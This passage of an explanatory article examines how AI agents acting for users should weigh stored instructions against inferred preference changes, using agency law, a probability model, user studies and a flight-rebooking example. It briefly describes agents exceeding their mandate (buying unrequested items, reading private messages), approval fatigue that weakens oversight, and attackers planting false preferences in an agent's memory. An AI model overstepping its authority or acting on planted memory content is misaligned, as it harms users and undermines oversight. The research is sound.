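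An agent could plausibly help create the preferences it records. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose an agent suggests an aisle seat to someone who doesn't care, and she accepts. She may begin to like aisle seats, and the agent then records that preference. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes such routines as joint products of user and assistant, with the range of options narrowing over time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that other experiences can weaken this process as well as strengthen it, so it doesn't have to escalate.

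*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to who its user is becoming. In its model, tying assistants more closely to the past made people worse off, and faster learning offset some of the harm. But an agent that learns quickly from choices it prompted will also reinforce its own suggestions quickly, so it should give more weight to choices the user made unprompted.

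### One error across many users

If the daughter misreads her mother's form, she harms one patient. Relatives' mistakes may share a bias toward treatment, but no single change makes thousands of relatives forget the same thing. If a software update made an agent discard travel preferences more than six months old, a million users with a rule like the man's could all lose it on the same night, and each would see only one odd booking.

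A provider can also fix such an error for everyone at once, if someone notices it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of supervising human agents will work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions people can't interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue by contrast that software may be easier to restrain than people are by law, because agents usually act through interfaces that other companies control, and those companies can refuse a request before it does any damage.

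### Whether agency and fiduciary law should apply

Some legal scholars want the law to treat software agents like human agents. Desai and Riedl disagree because a program, unlike a person, can't fear a lawsuit. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. Kolt also finds the law useful for identifying problems of information, authority and loyalty, but thinks solving them will take new legal and technical infrastructure.

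Authority is probably easier to build than loyalty. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that identify the agent, the user it acts for and what it may do. A booking service could then enforce a spending limit itself instead of trusting the agent to remember it. But a spending limit can't ensure loyalty. Both prices in Riedl and Desai's example are under $500, so a $500 limit would allow either purchase.

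Human agents owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents. The agent must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific transaction or type of transaction. A vague sentence about "partners" in an app's terms of service would probably not meet these requirements.

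But these duties apply only if the company is the user's agent, and the company can deny that it is. DeMott describes a lawsuit by customers who had bid for hotel rooms on Priceline. The company found rooms at lower rates and kept the difference without telling them. An agent who did this would plainly have breached its duty, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the customers hadn't plausibly alleged that Priceline was their agent.

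Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI systems owe users no fiduciary duty but should. Under such a duty, a chatbot would have to tell a user asking about business loans that payday lenders fund its platform. Critics may object that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty, but Erickson answers that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the system. That seems right, since the Restatement's definition of agency also requires the agent to consent to the role. He answers the objection that this would be impractical by pointing out that law firms and medical offices manage it.

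A harder objection is that a loyal adviser might become a bossy one. Erickson's models include doctors and parents, who sometimes refuse requests for a person's own good, and he accepts that it is hard to say which harms an AI system should prevent. For example, he would let it give information about vaping, along with a warning. DeMott's account of agency better suits an adult who can make her own decisions, because the agent owes her loyalty but doesn't judge her best interests. Under that duty, the man's provider couldn't choose his flight based on its $20 commission, or stop him from spending the night in an airport to save $400.

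## When to follow the record, act on inference, or ask

Even a perfectly loyal agent has to decide what to do when a user's stored instruction and her recent behavior suggest different choices. It can follow the record, act on its estimate of what she wants now, or ask her. If she has just given a clear new instruction, it replaces the old one, provided she is a capable adult and didn't earlier ask the agent to hold her to the old one.

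### Three policies

An agent that follows a user's recorded instructions until she revokes them is predictable, because she knows what she told it. This policy works best when the instruction is recent and specific and includes her reason, and it still works when nobody can reach her. It usually fails when her circumstances change and nobody updates the instruction. A woman who told her agent during pregnancy to plan dinners without pork might still be getting them two years after the birth.

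Acting on what the user seems to want now suits choices that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to correct, because the agent sees many examples and a wrong guess does little harm. The typical failure is to treat an unusual event as a change of mind, as when the woman orders pork dumplings for a visiting friend. She also can't dispute a guess she doesn't know about.

When the record and the agent's inference differ, asking the user works best if a mistake would be serious and she can answer in time. But if the agent asks too often, she may start approving things without reading them. The agent also can't ask about a difference it hasn't noticed, so if she has changed her mind but done nothing to show it, the agent will follow the old record.

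### A two-option model

A simple model can show when each policy makes sense. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a user once asked for option A, but her recent behavior suggests that she now wants B. Let q be the chance, before the agent considers this behavior, that the record still holds. Let a be the accuracy of the agent's inference, meaning the chance that it picks A if she wants A, or B if she wants B. Assume for now that the inference is independent of the record.

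Take q = 0.8 and a = 0.7, and imagine 100 users with the same record. Eighty of them still want A, and the inference wrongly picks B for 24 of those. The other 20 want B, and the inference correctly picks it for 14. The inference therefore contradicts the record for 38 users, and 24 of them, or 63%, still want what they originally asked for. In general, after a contradiction:

chance that the record still holds = q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a]

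This falls below one half exactly when a is greater than q, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agent should act on the inference only in that case. With these numbers, it should keep following the record, but with less confidence than before.

The same rule applies to surrogates. Relatives predict patients' choices with about 68% accuracy, so a daughter's independent guess shouldn't override a directive that clearly covers the decision and has a 75% chance of still matching what the patient wants.

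The result fails if the inference came from the record itself. For example, a model may have written a line in the user's profile from her original instruction and reversed its meaning. The contradiction then comes from a copying error and is no evidence about the user, so the chance that the record holds stays at 80%. An agent that treated two such lines as independent guesses, each 70% accurate, would put the chance at 42% and override an instruction it had no reason to doubt.

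An agent can also make the opposite mistake and count the original instruction twice. A model might read the instruction together with three years of orders and conclude that there is a 70% chance the user wants B. If that estimate is sound, it already takes the instruction into account, and the record has a 30% chance of holding. An agent that put the estimate through the formula would get 63% instead. So an agent needs to store where each inference came from, or it can't weigh the inference properly.

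### How a record ages

The value of q should fall as a record gets older. Suppose a preference flips between the two options at random, at an average rate of r per month, and the record was correct when the user made it. She wants A today if her preference has flipped an even number of times since then. After t months, the chance of that is:

q = ½(1 + e^(−2rt))

At r = 0.1 a month, q is 0.65 after six months. q never falls below one half, because even a very old record is no less accurate than a coin toss. The table also covers the case where an independent inference with 70% accuracy contradicts the record.

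| Age of record | q at r = 0.1 | After a contradiction | q at r = 0.01 | After a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 24 months | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The agent should start acting on the inference instead of the record after about four and a half months at the faster rate, and after nearly four years at the slower rate. Real rates vary at least this much. The 19% of advanced cancer patients who switched goals within a month imply an r of about 0.24, if all of those switches were real changes rather than stray answers.

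One expiry date therefore can't suit every preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent memory in which different kinds of preference decay at different rates. Without fresh support, and other things being equal, the agent's confidence halves in about 69 days for a user's lasting values, a week for preferences tied to one project or setting, and a day and a half for passing goals. When the researchers let the system learn the three rates, the rates converged, and the share of users' genuine preference changes that the agent followed fell by about three percentage points.

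The formula also assumes that preferences change at a steady rate, but many change after an event such as a hospital stay, a bereavement or a new job. An agent should lower q when it learns of such an event, even if the record is only a week old.

### When a question is worth the interruption

With q = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the record is still the agent's best guess, but it has a 37% chance of being wrong. Suppose a question costs the user $1 worth of attention. If an error would cost her $50, acting without asking has an expected cost of $18.50, so the agent should ask. If an error would cost $2, the expected cost is 74 cents, so the agent should act without asking. The break-even point is an error that costs about $2.70.

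Users also sometimes answer wrongly. If 11% of answers are wrong, asking cuts the chance of error from 37% to 11%, which still saves an expected $13 when an error costs $50. Hossain and colleagues prove in general that, for choices like this one, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error without asking is greater than the chance of a wrong answer plus the cost of asking divided by the loss from an error.

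*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to choices with many options and many possible questions. For each question, the agent considers the answers the user might give, estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, then repeats the process until no question has a positive result.

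Tests of the method covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, shopping and flights. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. Across 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. It did worse when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty in one guessing game, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero.

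These calculations assume that the agent gets only one chance. But if changing an aisle seat takes the user as much effort as answering a question about it, the agent should pick a seat without asking, because changing the seat when it's wrong costs her 37 cents on average, while a question costs her $1 every time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an agent that compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total than the other methods tested.

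REVOIR also planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. That advantage came from giving REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about as many preferences as the agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

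More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort. The models apparently used the extra effort to improve their answer to whatever they assumed the user meant.

### Unequal and irreversible losses

The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Let p be the chance that the record holds after the agent has considered all the evidence. The agent should act on the inference only if:

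p × (loss from wrongly dropping the record) < (1 − p) × (loss from wrongly following it)

The woman who has stopped eating pork loses perhaps $2 worth of enjoyment if her agent wrongly leaves pork out of a dinner. If it wrongly serves her pork, she might put the loss at $50 or more. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that her rule still holds, serving pork has an expected cost of $5, compared with $1.80 for leaving it out. The agent should keep following the rule until the chance that it holds falls below about 4%, and it could ask her long before then.

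When a mistake would be permanent, the agent should look for a step it can undo. Suppose a woman told her agent in January to delete old emails to save space, and her husband died in June. The instruction may still hold for almost everything in her mailbox. But the agent can't restore her husband's messages after deleting them, and moving them to an archive costs a few cents. It should archive them and tell her at a suitable time.

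The daughter of the woman with pneumonia faces a similar choice. If the doctors start the ventilator and her mother wouldn't have wanted it, they can withdraw it later, though her mother will have spent some days on a machine she had refused. If they withhold it and her mother would have wanted it, she may die. This is a fairly strong argument for a short trial, though it would be much weaker if her mother had said that even a few days on a ventilator would be intolerable.

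A question also becomes less useful once the agent has committed to an approach. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for 84 coding, office and other multi-step tasks, then supplied the missing information at different points. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal made no difference. Learning missing details about which data to use helped until about halfway through.

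Some of these samples were small, but the pattern makes sense. An agent planning a trip should ask whether it is for work or pleasure before paying for a nonrefundable hotel, but it can ask about meals later.

Agents didn't time their own questions well. When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked typically waited until around the middle of the task, which was too late for most questions about goals. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

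### Questions before acting and feedback afterwards

An agent can ask about a preference only if it detects that it might be wrong. Liang, Kruk and colleagues tested this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (February 2026) with a method they call PAHF. Before acting, a PAHF agent searches its notes about the user and asks a question if the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help. If the user objects to the result, the agent revises its notes.

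In their example, Kate asks for her favorite drink. The agent asks which one she means, learns it is Coke, and stores that. The next day she is sleepy, and it brings her Coke again. She explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. Later she switches to coffee, and the agent finds out only because she objects to the tea.

Liang and colleagues simulated 40 users giving instructions to a household or office robot and 20 users shopping online. The agents first learned each user's preferences. The researchers then changed the preferences and gave the agents time to adapt. They tested the agents after each stage, allowing them to use only their notes. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly.

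| Agent | Robot tasks, original preferences | Robot tasks, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Questions only | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Feedback only | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| PAHF (both) | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes were out of date but unambiguous, so it kept acting on them instead of asking. The same agent improved in the shopping tasks, so this failure isn't inevitable. But in every test, it did worse than the agents that received feedback.

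Feedback alone did almost as well as feedback and questions together. The questions helped most at the start, when an agent without them had to learn by making mistakes. These results support having the agent ask when it has no relevant record and rely on corrections to learn that a record is out of date.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for feedback. If preferences change and the agent never receives corrections, it keeps making mistakes in a fixed share of tasks. If it updates after the first error that follows each change, it makes about one mistake per change.

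That argument depends on the user objecting every time, as the simulated users did. A real user may accept a drink she didn't want because complaining is too much trouble. She may also object once for a reason unrelated to any lasting preference. PAHF replaces the old note when it merges in a correction, so one such objection could erase a preference she still holds. It would be safer to keep the old note, with its date, until a second piece of evidence supports the change.

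### Approval fatigue

Asking users whenever the record and the inference differ protects them only if they read the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

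Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was announcing this automated check as its new default. The testers also had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the results are a serious problem for any agent that learns from approvals. Late in a session, testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, close to the share of all commands that ordinary users approve. An approval at that point gives almost no information about what the person wants.

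Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Among those who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

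Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let through actions that looked safe and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

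The group with advance rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that judged every action and 54% for the group with the automated filter. Only the difference between the advance-rules group and the group that judged every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

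Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, but somebody offered travel insurance for $12 may decide that she wants it. The experiment also put no real money or messages at stake. Still, it shows that an "ask" rule postpones the decision, and that people often approve things they never asked for.

Permission requests can also be hard to judge, even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

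Agents could ask less often and about larger parts of a task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that show the user a plan to approve instead of every step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they look at plans more closely, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. A single check at the end isn't ideal either. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people from a university community, who preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

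Another approach is to let the agent work freely where its mistakes can't spread. Anthropic reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off workspace, cut permission requests by 84%. The everyday equivalent might be an unsent draft or a refundable booking.

An agent could also try to learn when its user wants to be asked, but for important decisions, users should be able to set this directly. In MemPABench, Li and colleagues found that agents chose the right setting less often for preferences about their actions, such as whether to ask first, than for preferences about how their replies read. Even when told to collect missing details from the user, the agents often asked too little and made assumptions about the rest.

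### Rebooking the flight from Lisbon

The man in Lisbon is asleep at 1:10 a.m. when his agent receives a notice that the airline has canceled his morning flight. The details and dollar values below are hypothetical.

The agent starts with the record. Six months ago its user wrote, "Look for the cheapest fare, and never book me an overnight connection again." The agent stored his words, the date and his reason for writing them, a night he had just spent on an airport floor. He has also allowed it to spend up to $150 on a rebooking without asking him.

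Next, it looks for evidence that his wishes have changed. Last month he booked a trip himself and chose an overnight connection that saved him $90. Before considering that trip, the agent puts the chance that his rule still holds at 80%. It treats the trip as an independent sign, with 70% accuracy, that he no longer minds. This lowers the chance to 63%.

The agent then estimates that if he still hates overnight connections, booking one would leave him about $250 worse off, even after the saving on the fare. If he would now rather save the money, the direct flight would waste about $300. The expected loss is therefore about $160 for the overnight connection and $110 for the direct flight, so the direct flight is the better guess.

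But the agent has no authority to buy it, because it costs far more than his $150 limit. The overnight connection is within the limit, but his rule forbids it. A good estimate of what he wants doesn't remove either restriction.

The agent could wake him with a call. An answer would save an expected $110, so calling would be worthwhile even if his lost sleep is valued at $20 and there is only a 50% chance that he picks up. However, the airline will hold a seat on the direct flight until 7 a.m. for $15. The agent can pay for that within his limit and message him at 6 a.m., when he usually gets up. This costs about $16 in total and lets him sleep, and he will probably give a better answer when he is awake.

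At 6 a.m. the agent sends this message:

"Your morning flight was canceled. You can take a direct flight home that arrives at 2 p.m. today, or one with an overnight connection that arrives at 9 a.m. tomorrow and costs $400 less. In the spring you asked me never to book overnight connections. I've paid $15 to hold a direct seat until 7 a.m. Which flight do you want?"

The message gives the price difference and both arrival times. It also includes the old rule, so that he can correct it, and the $15 the agent has already spent. The app doesn't select either flight for him.

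He replies, "The cheap one, just this once," so the agent's best guess was wrong. The agent books the overnight connection, releases the direct seat, and confirms that it will keep his rule for future trips. If he hadn't written "just this once", the agent could have waited until he was home to ask whether he wanted to drop the rule.

The agent's log might look like this:

| Time | Action | Reason |
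|---|---|---|
| 1:10 a.m. | Found the cancellation and booked nothing | The direct flight exceeds the $150 limit, and his rule excludes the overnight connection |
| 1:14 a.m. | Paid $15 to hold a direct seat until 7 a.m. | The cost is within the limit, and the hold keeps both flights available |
| 6:00 a.m. | Asked him to choose | His rule and last month's booking conflict |
| 6:08 a.m. | Booked the overnight connection and released the direct seat | He chose it |
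| 6:09 a.m. | Stored an exception for this trip and left the rule active | He wrote "just this once" |

The log keeps his statements separate from the agent's guesses. The agent's estimate that the rule had a 63% chance of holding shouldn't go into memory as a preference, because a later summary might turn it into "doesn't mind overnight connections". If he makes several more exceptions, the agent can ask him once whether he still wants the rule.

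If no hold had been available, the agent should have called him at 1:15 a.m. If he hadn't answered, it would still have lacked authority to book either flight. It could have kept calling and looked for other routes, but he might have lost the direct seat. That would have been a result of the limits he set, and a good reason for the agent to ask him the next day what to do if this happens again.

### What the model leaves out

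Many conflicts have more than two possible answers. If the man likes direct flights for work and cheap ones for holidays, the agent should keep both preferences and record where each applies. Hossain and colleagues' system can narrow an old preference to one setting, add a new one, or set a claim aside until more evidence supports it. When simulated users' preferences changed with the setting, it correctly narrowed the old preference in 71% of cases. A simpler memory that replaced old preferences with new ones narrowed them correctly in 4%.

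The model also assumes that evidence about the user comes from the user. An attacker could hide a sentence in a web page or shared document saying the user now prefers something else. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a memory system that favored recent information accepted 86% of genuine changes, but 52% of planted preferences also affected its responses. Their system accepted 84% of genuine changes and cut the success of planted ones to 12%, although an attacker who adapted to it succeeded 25% of the time. An agent should check where a surprising preference came from before acting on it, for example by asking the user.

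An agent will rarely have good estimates of q, a and r. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably reliable when the models were guessing animals, but less so for medical diagnosis. The dollar values are also uncertain, and somebody has to choose them. If a provider sets a high cost for asking, its agent will ask fewer questions and make more decisions itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set this cost, which seems better.

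The most important thing the model omits is the user's right to decide how an agent represents her. It defines the best policy as the one that most often gives her what she wants, with the least burden. But she may also care how the agent reaches its decisions. Dialysis patients varied widely in how much freedom they would give others to depart from their directives, and an AI agent's users probably differ as much.

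A user should be able to choose, for each kind of decision, whether the agent follows her record, acts on inference, or asks. She might want it to follow her rules on food exactly, guess freely about seats, and ask before it writes to her family. Dong and colleagues add that users should be able to decline an agent's questions. She may also not want the agent to infer anything from her behavior, even if its service gets worse.

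Yan's results suggest that a general choice between "allow", "ask" and "never" will give an agent little guidance, because most people choose "ask". Concrete questions may work better, such as how much the agent may spend if a flight is canceled at night and the user doesn't answer the phone. Once the user has decided, the agent shouldn't override her decision just because it is confident in its own guess. If she has told it to keep pork out of her dinners until she says otherwise, it should do so even if it correctly predicts that she would enjoy pork dumplings.
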